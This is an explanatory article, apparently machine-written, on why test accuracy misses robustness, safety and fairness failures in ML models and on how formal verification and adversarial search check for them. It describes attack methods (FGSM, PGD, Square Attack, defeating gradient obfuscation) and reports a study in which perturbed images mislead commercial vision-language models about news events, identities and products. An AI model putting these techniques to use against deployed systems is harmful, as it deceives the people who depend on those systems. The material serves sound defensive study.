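# Robustness, safety and fairness failures in machine learning models, and how to check for them with formal methods

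## Why a good test score is not enough

Machine learning builds software by fitting a mathematical function, called a model, to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules by hand. Models read medical scans, rank job applications and steer vehicles. Developers usually judge a model by its score on examples kept back from training, but a model with an excellent score can still fail in ways the score does not measure. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically, provide a different kind of evidence.

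### What a trained model is

Most work on proving properties of models concerns neural networks. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats a network as a graph of small operations that together turn one list of numbers into another. For a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, the input list holds 784 brightness values. Each unit multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds another constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The book's smallest example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), has a single input. An input of 3 gives 7, while an input of −2 gives −3 before the ReLU and 0 after it.

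Real networks stack such units in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the one before. In a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, the last layer produces one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the answer. A network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases. With its weights fixed, it is also an ordinary function, so the same input always gives the same output.

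To train a model, the developer collects examples with known answers and chooses a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the right answer (for instance, the squared difference). Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out which small change to each weight would lower the average loss, makes those changes, and repeats until the loss stops falling much. Albarghouthi points out that this objective, lowering the average loss, does not explicitly include robustness, and that the resulting networks are generally not very robust to small changes in the input.

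Test accuracy is an average. The developer runs the finished model on examples it did not train on and calculates the share it gets right, so 9,900 correct out of 10,000 is 99%. This estimates how often the model will be right on further examples drawn in the same way. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) notes that accuracy and similar metrics offer no formal guarantee.

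### Failures that the score leaves out

A model is not robust if a tiny change to its input can flip its answer. Wing (2021) describes a classifier that called a benign skin lesion malignant after someone added noise to the photograph. Researchers call such doctored inputs adversarial examples. A system is unsafe if it can reach a state that it must never enter, such as when a robot's controller outputs "right" while a person is standing to its right. A model is unfair if, for example, a man and a woman with the same income, debts and payment record apply for a loan and it approves only the man.

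A model with any of these three failures can still be highly accurate. The test set may well include the clean photograph of the lesion, which the model classifies correctly. The situation in which the robot fails may be too rare to appear in the test set. The loan example is worse, because the "right answers" in a lending dataset may be the past decisions of loan officers. If those officers favoured men, a model that reproduces their bias will score higher than one that does not.

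### What clean tests establish

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a model is likely to fail. Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of inputs, and n independent random tests turn up no failure. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which that probability is at least 5% satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the "rule of three", which says that after n tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting new operations with no complications.

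For a model that passes all 10,000 of its tests, the bound is 0.03%. This is the best case, since most models make some mistakes in 10,000 tries. The bound also depends on two conditions that are easy to break. First, the tests must be independent, and 10,000 consecutive frames from one video amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. Second, the tests must all be of the current model. If a developer finds a failure and retrains the model, the earlier tests no longer count, because they tested a different function.

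*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that the rule of three is often too pessimistic because it ignores prior knowledge. Its example is a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the older agent's known risk of 0.15%. Starting from the older agent's record and updating on the 167 patients gives an upper limit of 0.11%. The paper also shows that a seemingly cautious bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. One author's newborn daughter was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder near 2%, while using the paper's best estimate of that rate put it at about 5%. The criticism is fair,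 but prior knowledge helps only where relevant experience exists, and it is often unclear which earlier system is comparable to a newly trained network.

Some uses, such as aviation, need failure rates far below 0.03%. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets limits for failures on airliners according to their consequences. Major failures should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less, hazardous ones 10⁻⁷, and catastrophic ones, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, showing 10⁻⁹ would take three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure.

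Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA about conventional software for life-critical uses such as aircraft control. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If ten copies of a system that just met this target ran around the clock, the expected wait for the first failure would be about 114,000 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so the target allows a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At ten inputs a second, a controller that failed on 0.03% of them would fail about eleven times an hour. Some wrong outputs would not bring down an aircraft. Designers also add backups, but Butler and Finelli found no adequate grounds for assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and the assumption is probably even less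 justified for two networks trained on the same data.

Regulators therefore do not rely on test counts. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it lets manufacturers use "development assurance". This is a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete, and verifying the design against them. It is hard to apply to a learned model because the model's millions of weights do not correspond to written requirements.

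### When the bound lapses

The 3/n figure holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose a lesion classifier fails on every photograph from one type of camera and on no others, and that camera took one in 10,000 of the pictures at the hospital that supplied the test data. The classifier then has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 random tests without an error. At a clinic where the same camera takes a third of the pictures, it will fail a third of the time, a rate that can't be calculated from the hospital's data alone.

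Adversaries are even harder to allow for, because they don't choose inputs at random. If one input in a million makes a malware detector fail, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) explains that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of failing inputs, since finding n of them shows that at least n exist, while security requires an upper bound. The rule of three gives an upper bound only on how often random inputs fail, which no longer matters when an attacker chooses the inputs.

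Models can also be tested with a program that searches for inputs that make them fail. This is worth doing and finds many failures, but a search that finds none may have been too weak. Goodfellow and Papernot warn that a model that withstands one quick attack method may fail against a slower one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes networks that the α,β-CROWN team contributed to that year's edition of the field's yearly contest, with counterexamples deliberately planted where standard attacks have trouble finding them.

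### What a proof adds

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set at once. It starts from a specification, which states precisely which inputs are covered and what their outputs must satisfy. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) writes the input condition as φ and the output condition as ψ. A verifier is a program that either proves that ψ(N(x)) is true for a network N and every input x that meets φ, or produces a counterexample, which is an input that meets φ but whose output violates ψ.

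The one-unit network from earlier shows how proof differs from testing. We want to establish that f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) never exceeds 3 for any x between 0 and 1. No number of trials could do this, since there are infinitely many such x. But 2x + 1 grows with x, so it runs from 1 to 3 over that range, and the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the bound holds for every x in the range. If the claim were instead that f never exceeds 2.5, the input x = 0.9 would refute it, since f(0.9) = 2.8.

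*FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of networks, defines two properties of verifiers that matter throughout the field. A verifier is sound if whatever it certifies is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every property that is true. Neither is worth much alone, because a program that always returned "don't know" would be sound and one that always returned "proved" would be complete. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they calculate with rough limits. For example, if an output never exceeds 2.9 but the verifier can establish only that it stays below 3.4, the verifier will return "don't know" for the true claim that the output stays below 3. This result gives the developer no evidence of a fault in the model, but no proof of the claim either.

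| | Testing | Attack | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs examined | A random sample | Inputs that a search program picks to cause failure | Every input in a stated set |
| Meaning of a clean result | Failures are rare among inputs from the same source | This search found nothing | No input in the set fails, if the verifier is sound |
| Main weakness | Rare, hostile or unfamiliar inputs | A better search may succeed | High cost; no guarantee outside the set |

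*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, describes verification as producing a certificate rather than a test-set score. For the most popular kinds of network and property, exact verification is NP-complete, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), so the time that every known exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The same paper puts the practical limit at a few million neurons. Dolcetti and colleagues measure size in parameters, the learned numbers inside a model, and report that the contest's benchmark networks have from a few hundred to a few million, while large language models can have hundreds of billions.

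### What changes when the program is learned

Engineers have verified chips, device drivers and cloud software in this way for years. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing asks what changes when a machine learning model replaces the program. Traditionally, engineers show that M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M satisfies the property P. If M interacts with its environment, they also state assumptions E about that environment and show that E, M ⊨ P.

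One difference is probability. A model takes in messy data from the world and returns answers with some degree of confidence. Properties such as fairness often concern averages over many people, whereas a classical property is either true or false of each run. The numbers on a network's connections are ordinary real numbers, which can be negative or greater than one, so Wing goes too far in describing them as probabilities. The distinction matters because a trained classifier is a fixed function that a verifier can reason about exactly, and the uncertainty lies in which inputs it will receive.

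Wing considers the other difference, the role of data, perhaps the more significant. Developers build a model from available data so that it will work on unseen data, so a proof about the model should include explicit assumptions about the unseen data. Wing writes this as D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the unseen data, M is the model and P is the property to be proved. The property doesn't need to hold for all conceivable data, only for the kinds that the real world produces. A hiring model, for example, should be fair to future applicants as well as to the group it learned from. D is hard to trust because it describes data that nobody has seen, and its assumptions may be the same ones that went into building the model. Wing suggests checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it, but both approaches require someone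 to judge whether D resembles the real world.

Most existing proofs apply to a specified set of inputs, typically all those within a small distance of one known example, rather than to a distribution. But Goodfellow and Papernot observe that no one can list in advance all the natural inputs around which such a guarantee would be needed.

### Who needs a proof

Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads the development of α,β-CROWN, the verifier whose team planted those hidden counterexamples. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Zhang said that developers should know about problems of robustness, safety and fairness and "should not blindly trust AI models". Zhang called verification "essential" for aircraft and medical devices, because of safety needs or regulation, but "an overkill" for advertising and product recommendation, because obtaining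 the guarantees is a very involved process. When a proof is needed, the manufacturer runs the verifier before the product ships, much as it would test any other software.

Zhang has an obvious interest in verification, so Zhang's dismissal of it for recommendations is more persuasive. But many uses fall between the two extremes, such as a lending model, which cannot crash an aircraft but can wrongly refuse thousands of people. Zhang sees a role for verification in such human-centred uses, including for fairness. Dolcetti and colleagues report that even simple analyses take anywhere from seconds to days, but the developer needs to repeat them only when the model changes, so time is less of an obstacle in these uses than it may seem.

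## Writing down what the model must do

A verifier can only check a property that is stated mathematically, so the developer must first turn a wish such as "be safe" into a specification. For example, the robot discussed earlier must not move right when a person is standing there. If it has a distance sensor on that side, the developer can write a precondition on the inputs (the sensor reads less than 0.5 metres) and a postcondition on the outputs ("right" does not get the highest score). If it has only a camera, no one knows how to write the precondition as a formula.

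Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write a specification for a network f as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", where X is the set of inputs that meet the precondition and ψ is the condition the output must satisfy. Verifiers check whether X contains a counterexample, since the specification holds exactly when there is none. Constraint solvers can already do this kind of search, which looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions, and a counterexample gives the developer a concrete failure to study. "Unsat" is therefore the good result, meaning that no violating input exists, while "sat" means that the verifier has found one.

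### Four types of property

| Property | Formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: class of f(x) = class of f(x₀) | Small changes to a known input x₀ leave the answer unchanged |
| Monotonicity | for all x ≤ x′: f(x) ≤ f(x′) | Raising an input never lowers the output |
| Output range ("if-then") | for all x with l ≤ x ≤ u: a ≤ f(x) ≤ b | If the inputs lie in these ranges, the output lies in that one |
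| Comparison of two runs | for all x, x′ with R(x, x′): S(f(x), f(x′)) | If two inputs stand in relation R, their outputs stand in relation S |

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single input, so with ε = 0.1 every pixel of an image may change by up to 0.1 at the same time. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the postcondition is that the correct digit scores higher than each of the other nine. The verifier therefore looks for an image for which at least one of those nine scores as high or higher.

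Some properties, called *hypersafety* properties, compare a model's outputs on two inputs. One is monotonicity, which matters, for example, in databases that use a network to estimate how many records a query will return, because a broader query should never get a smaller estimate. Another is global robustness, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have outputs within some δ. Individual fairness also has this form. A counterexample to such a property is a pair of inputs, each of which may look fine on its own. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial talk, applies hypersafety to networks that estimate the distance an aircraft needs to stop.

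### A network that predicts wear

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, present a network from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical parts such as bearings. It takes a window of successive sensor measurements, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and outputs a single number. Collins studied the network with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose *IPC Project ForMuLA* says that maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes three versions of the network and three types of property.

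The robustness property starts from a recorded input x₀ in the test data. Between 2 and 16 of its numbers may vary, by 5% to 40% depending on the instance, while the rest stay fixed. Because the output is a quantity and not a category, the developer also has to choose a tolerance d and require f(x) to stay between f(x₀) − d and f(x₀) + d. Suppose the network estimates 100 hours for x₀, d is 10 hours, and two readings of 0.50 and 0.80 may vary by 10%. X is then a rectangle, with the first reading between 0.45 and 0.55 and the second between 0.72 and 0.88. The verifier looks for a point in this rectangle where the estimate is below 90 or above 110. With 16 free readings, X is a box with 65,536 corners, and testing them all would not be enough, because a ReLU network can reach its highest or lowest value in the interior. A symmetric tolerance also allows the same error in both directions, although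 an estimate 10 hours too high is more dangerous than one 10 hours too low, since it leaves a worn part in service.

Bearings don't repair themselves, so readings that indicate more wear should not raise the estimate. The monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a recorded input. If higher readings mean more wear, the local property requires f(x) ≤ f(x₀) for every shifted input x. This is easy to check because f(x₀) is a known number, but it is weaker than the formula in the table. If the estimate is 100 hours at x₀, 90 after a 10% shift and 95 after a 20% shift, the local property holds even though the estimate rises from 90 to 95.

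The if-then properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. For example, a property might require the estimated remaining life to be under 50 hours if certain readings are all above the level typical of a badly worn bearing. These properties don't refer to any recorded input. Wider input ranges cover more situations but usually make the proof harder.

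An airline would want the network to be robust and monotonic everywhere. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) replaces these global properties with local ones around the points of the test dataset. It leaves for later work the evidence that this substitution is adequate and a bound on the error it introduces. The proofs don't apply to the gaps between the test points, so their value, like that of a test score, depends on how well the test data covers real use.

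The vocabulary also varies. In the Collins presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) uses "stability" for behaviour around training points, which most researchers call local robustness. Cofer keeps "robustness" for behaviour near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for.

### Physical laws as postconditions

Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand without overloading any equipment. AC optimal power flow is the mathematical version of this problem, and researchers train networks to predict its solutions from the demand at each point of the grid. The power-grid benchmark in the competition checks the predictions against four constraints. The net power at each node must equal the sum of the flows on the lines that meet there, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits. The postcondition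 is that no constraint is violated by more than a set threshold.

Such a property can be written without knowing the right answer for each pattern of demand, because physics and the equipment's ratings determine which answers are acceptable. The precondition is less satisfactory. It varies demand around a pattern with a known workable solution, and the benchmark's designers concede that these variations do not exactly match physical laws. They also set the size of the variation and the threshold according to how easily a standard attack could find a violation. This makes the benchmark a good test of verifiers, but a grid operator would need thresholds based on what the equipment can withstand.

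### The file formats

A verifier reads two files. The ONNX file contains the network, with its operations, connections and weights. The VNN-LIB file contains the specification, written as a description of a counterexample. Before 2020, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, each verifier had its own format. The earlier claim that f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) never exceeds 3 for x between 0 and 1 looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0, after an opening line that gives the version:

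```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 3.0))
```

The first two assertions are the precondition, and the third is the negation of the postcondition. No input satisfies all three, so the result is "unsat" and the claim is true. If the developer typed `>=` instead of `>` in the last line, the result would be "sat", because x = 1 gives exactly 3, and a true claim would appear to have a counterexample.

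*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in the first version of the format. It had no official grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible dialects. It assumed one network with one input and one output. It had no way to specify the type of number, although networks run in rounded floating-point arithmetic and many verifiers analyse them using exact real numbers. It also did not define the mathematical problem a file represents, so no one could prove that a verifier was solving the right one. Matthew Daggitt, a co-author, announced the release of version 2.0 on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, on 14 December 2025.

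The new version has a formal grammar and semantics, and a file can now declare several networks. To state monotonicity in full, the developer declares f and a second network marked `equal-to` f, then asserts that the first input is no larger than the second but the first output is larger. Previously, developers had to merge the two copies into a single ONNX file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. Another marker, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. The word `real` in the example lets the verifier ignore rounding, but the result may then not hold for the running program.

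ONNX still has no formal semantics, so Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to an abstract account of what a network file means, which someone must still supply for each version of ONNX. The grammar also lacks sine and cosine, which the power-grid benchmark needs, so the benchmark's designers add layers to the network that calculate the violations. Despite these gaps, adoption has been quick. Every benchmark in the 2026 competition's main track came with a 2.0 specification, and four others, including one on the monotonicity of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, came only in that version.

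### Specifications that miss their purpose

A verifier can prove that a model meets a useless specification as easily as a useful one. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark concerns indoor robots that must recognise objects when their camera moves. Some of its specifications cover only movements of up to a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of up to 0.00025 degrees. Such small ranges are fine for testing verifiers, which is the benchmark's purpose, but a robot's camera will shift by more than that whenever the robot rolls over a carpet.

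If ε is too large, the set includes inputs that should get a different answer. For example, if a reading from the bearing rises by 40%, the bearing may well be wearing out. A good network should then lower its estimate, but a strict robustness property would count this as a failure. No useful classifier can be locally robust around every input when the inputs form a continuous range. If the answer never changed within ε of any input, one could move between any two inputs in steps of at most ε without changing the answer, so the model would give every input the same answer. The developer therefore has to use knowledge of the application to choose ε and the inputs to centre it on. The known error of a sensor is a sensible starting point for ε.

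A precondition can also describe inputs that don't exist. If it requires x ≥ 0.6 and x ≤ 0.4, no counterexample is possible, and the verifier will report success whatever the network does. To catch this, the developer can delete the postcondition and ask the verifier for any input that satisfies the rest. The result should be "sat". A mistake with units will pass that check. Suppose training rescaled sensor readings from 0–500 to 0–1, but the specification still requires a value between 200 and 300. Many numbers satisfy this, but the network will never receive them. Trying the precondition on a few recorded inputs would reveal the error.

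### Concepts that have no formula

The precondition is much harder to write when the input comes from a camera. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that any array of pixel values is an image, but few make sense, and no one can describe which ones do. Stating that a car detects all pedestrians also requires knowing whether an image contains any and where they are. Anyone who could work that out from pixels without error would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) attributes the difficulty to the fact that logic works with symbols such as "pedestrian", and a pixel array contains none. Specifying a hand-written detector would be difficult for the same reason.

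Ideally, a specification would cover only realistic inputs. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), these usually have no precise mathematical definition, so most proofs cover small regions around known examples instead. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) argues that these regions contain only noisy versions of a reference point, which make up a tiny part of the input space. For example, if the reference point is a photograph of a pedestrian, a second photograph taken one step to the left is far outside the region.

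One way around this problem is to specify the whole system first. For an automatic braking system, the requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object" involves only positions and speeds, which are easy to write down. Engineers can work out from this requirement which detection errors matter. Missing a pedestrian for a single frame, for example, may be harmless at 100 metres but not at 10. Engineers then have a usable requirement for the detector without having to define "pedestrian", but they need a trustworthy model of the car, the camera and the road.

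Another option is to have a second network recognise the concept. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains one to detect stop signs, so that the property becomes "if the second network detects a stop sign, the driving network brakes". *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) takes a related approach with an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint, training an add-on to its last layers to recognise whether an image meets the precondition. In both cases a proof shows only that one learned component agrees with another. The specification doesn't cover stop signs that the second network misses. Training the second network on different data from the first, as the 2022 paper advises, makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

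Generative models, which produce images from a short description, make the precondition easier to read. *Generate and Verify* (2020) trains a network to turn a configuration, such as an object's position, into an image, and then verifies the generator and the perception network as one unit. Any counterexample is a configuration, which the generator can turn into an image for the developer to inspect. *CAMUS* proposes using a simulator in the same role. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a generator for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its inputs are four numbers instead of pixels: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two values between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce from those ranges. Whether real taxiways look like those images has to be checked empirically, and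 the proof does not cover a wet surface if the generator never learned to produce one.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* instead defines the input set by which of the network's units are active. Such a set can cover far more than a small region around one example, but people have difficulty telling what it contains. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* argues that people must be able to understand the limits of a specification, and a pattern of active units hardly meets that standard.

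Cofer calls perception the hardest use of machine learning to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are difficult to state. For the most critical aircraft functions, Cofer would begin with networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings, each with a known minimum and maximum, and leave images for later.

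## Searching for small input changes that cause errors

The quickest way to check a robustness specification is to search for a counterexample. Such searches nearly always succeed against image classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

### The discovery and the linear explanation

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that small changes to a picture can make a deep network mislabel it. They looked for the smallest change to a picture x that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. This is hard to solve directly, so they minimised c·‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′), where x′ is the altered picture. The first term grows with the size of the change, the loss is low when the network gives the chosen label, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Random noise caused far fewer errors than these changes did. Many of the altered pictures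 looked identical to the originals and also fooled networks with a different structure or different training data.

Researchers first attributed these errors to the complicated, non-linear shape of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. For example, a model might multiply each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results, with a positive total meaning "benign". Suppose the total is 0.8. If an attacker moves every input by 0.01 against the sign of its weight, each move lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.2, and the answer changes. In general, moving every input by ε in this way shifts the total by ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even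 if ε stays the same.

If the attacker picked the direction of each move at random, most of the moves would cancel out. The typical shift would be 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the shift from the deliberate attack. A developer who tests a model by adding random noise will therefore miss the problem.

In a real network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights, because it shows which way to move each input to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by ε in that direction, in a single step. In 2014 it raised one digit classifier's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Those models are now outdated, but stronger attacks still build on the method.

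### Projected gradient descent

One large step works poorly when the loss surface curves. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made a many-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard search. It searches for the change δ that maximises the loss L(x₀ + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where x₀ is the original input and y is its correct label. The allowed inputs form the "ε-ball" around x₀, which is a box under this measure of distance.

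1. Start from a random point in the ε-ball.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every input by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back: if an input is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If the label has not changed, restart from another random point.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the search starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

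Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks and each run climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures and found that the peaks had very similar heights. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Even so, a longer search with more starts found more errors. Their most robust digit classifier was right on 93.2% of digits after a search of 40 steps from one start, but on only 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starts, so the shorter search had missed errors on about 4% of digits.

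### When only the answers are visible

PGD needs the model's weights to calculate gradients, but an outside evaluator, like most attackers, may see only the outputs. If the outputs include scores, the search can use trial and error. The Square Attack changes random square patches of a picture and keeps each change that makes the correct category less likely. A standard run uses 5,000 queries. By comparison, estimating the gradient by changing each input value separately would take about 3,000 queries for a single step, even on a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. If the model returns only a label, the search can start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original while the label stays wrong.

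Another option is to run PGD on a different model and try the resulting adversarial examples on the target, but this can badly understate how vulnerable the target is. Mądry and colleagues trained a hardened classifier that correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs. Its accuracy fell only to 86.0% on adversarial examples made on an ordinary network of the same design, to 64.2% on examples from a separately trained hardened copy, and to 45.8% under direct attack.

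Transfer nevertheless works against commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models that were current in early 2026. These models answer questions about pictures, and the researchers had no access to their weights. They instead ran PGD on several open CLIP models, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers so that matching pictures and captions get similar numbers. They searched for a picture within 8/255 of the original whose numbers matched those of a chosen target.

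One experiment altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the moon landing, using the text "fake news" as the target. Each model was asked five times about each altered photograph. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%. In another experiment, four models looked at 90 altered portraits of celebrities. They failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%, so hiding an identity is much easier than replacing it. In a shopping test, every model preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one when shown the original pictures. After the researchers altered the picture of the $50 watch to resemble a Rolex, every model preferred the cheaper watch.

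The attack's changes can be visible in high-resolution pictures, and printed text makes the attack harder because the models read it. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed against every model. For a picture of a medicine box, they had to raise ε to 32/255. They also chose the originals and targets by hand, but a real attacker could do the same and test many versions in private before using one.

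### Attacks on physical objects

An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign does not control the pixels that reach the model, because the camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles. The search therefore has to maximise the average loss over many simulated views. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks of this kind on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars, whereas most earlier studies had used academic models. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of certain systems, but overall success rates were much lower than the earlier studies suggested.

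A likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attack has to work on every frame. If it has an independent 95% chance of working on each frame, its chance of working on 50 frames in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Storing locations could also help an attacker who wants to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection may be enough. Testing a model on its own can therefore overestimate or underestimate how vulnerable the whole system is.

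### Why a failed attack proves little

Many defences have looked strong only because they stopped the search from working. An early example was defensive distillation, which trains one network on the confidence scores of another. Existing attacks failed against it, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced stronger attacks and concluded that distillation adds little protection.

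When a network is very confident, its computed gradient can be zero. Suppose there are two categories and the correct one scores 200 points higher. The usual formula gives the wrong category a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by 100 changes no decision, but it reduces the lead to 2, which raises the wrong category's probability to 12% and makes the gradient usable again. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed this effect on a published defence, where rescaling the scores was enough to expose much of the weakness.

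*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes, such as raising the brightness to 0.69, leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards but calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding. The defence's designers had combined it with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, lower than the same kind of training achieved without the encoding. Another defence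 resized and padded each picture at random, and its designers had said that attacking many random choices at once was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over such choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

They also listed warning signs that a search is not working properly. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or an attack without access to the weights may beat one with access. Random sampling may find errors that PGD misses, or a larger ε may not make the attack succeed more often. A simple check is to set ε above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. The attack can then turn every picture into the same grey square, so if the model still seems to do better than guessing, the attack is not working properly. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence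 can pass all these checks and still be hiding its gradients.

By 2020 designers routinely tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built to exploit a particular defence. Still, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them this way. No single method worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

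Croce and Hein instead built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these replaces the usual loss with the correct category's lead over the runner-up, divided by the gap between first and third place. Scores of 10, 8 and 5 give 2/5, and so do scores of 1,000, 800 and 500, so extreme confidence no longer hides errors. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was over ten percentage points.

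This made results comparable, because designers no longer chose the attacks on their own defences. Researchers still use the suite, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test, and a developer with a new kind of defence should still pay someone to attack it by hand.

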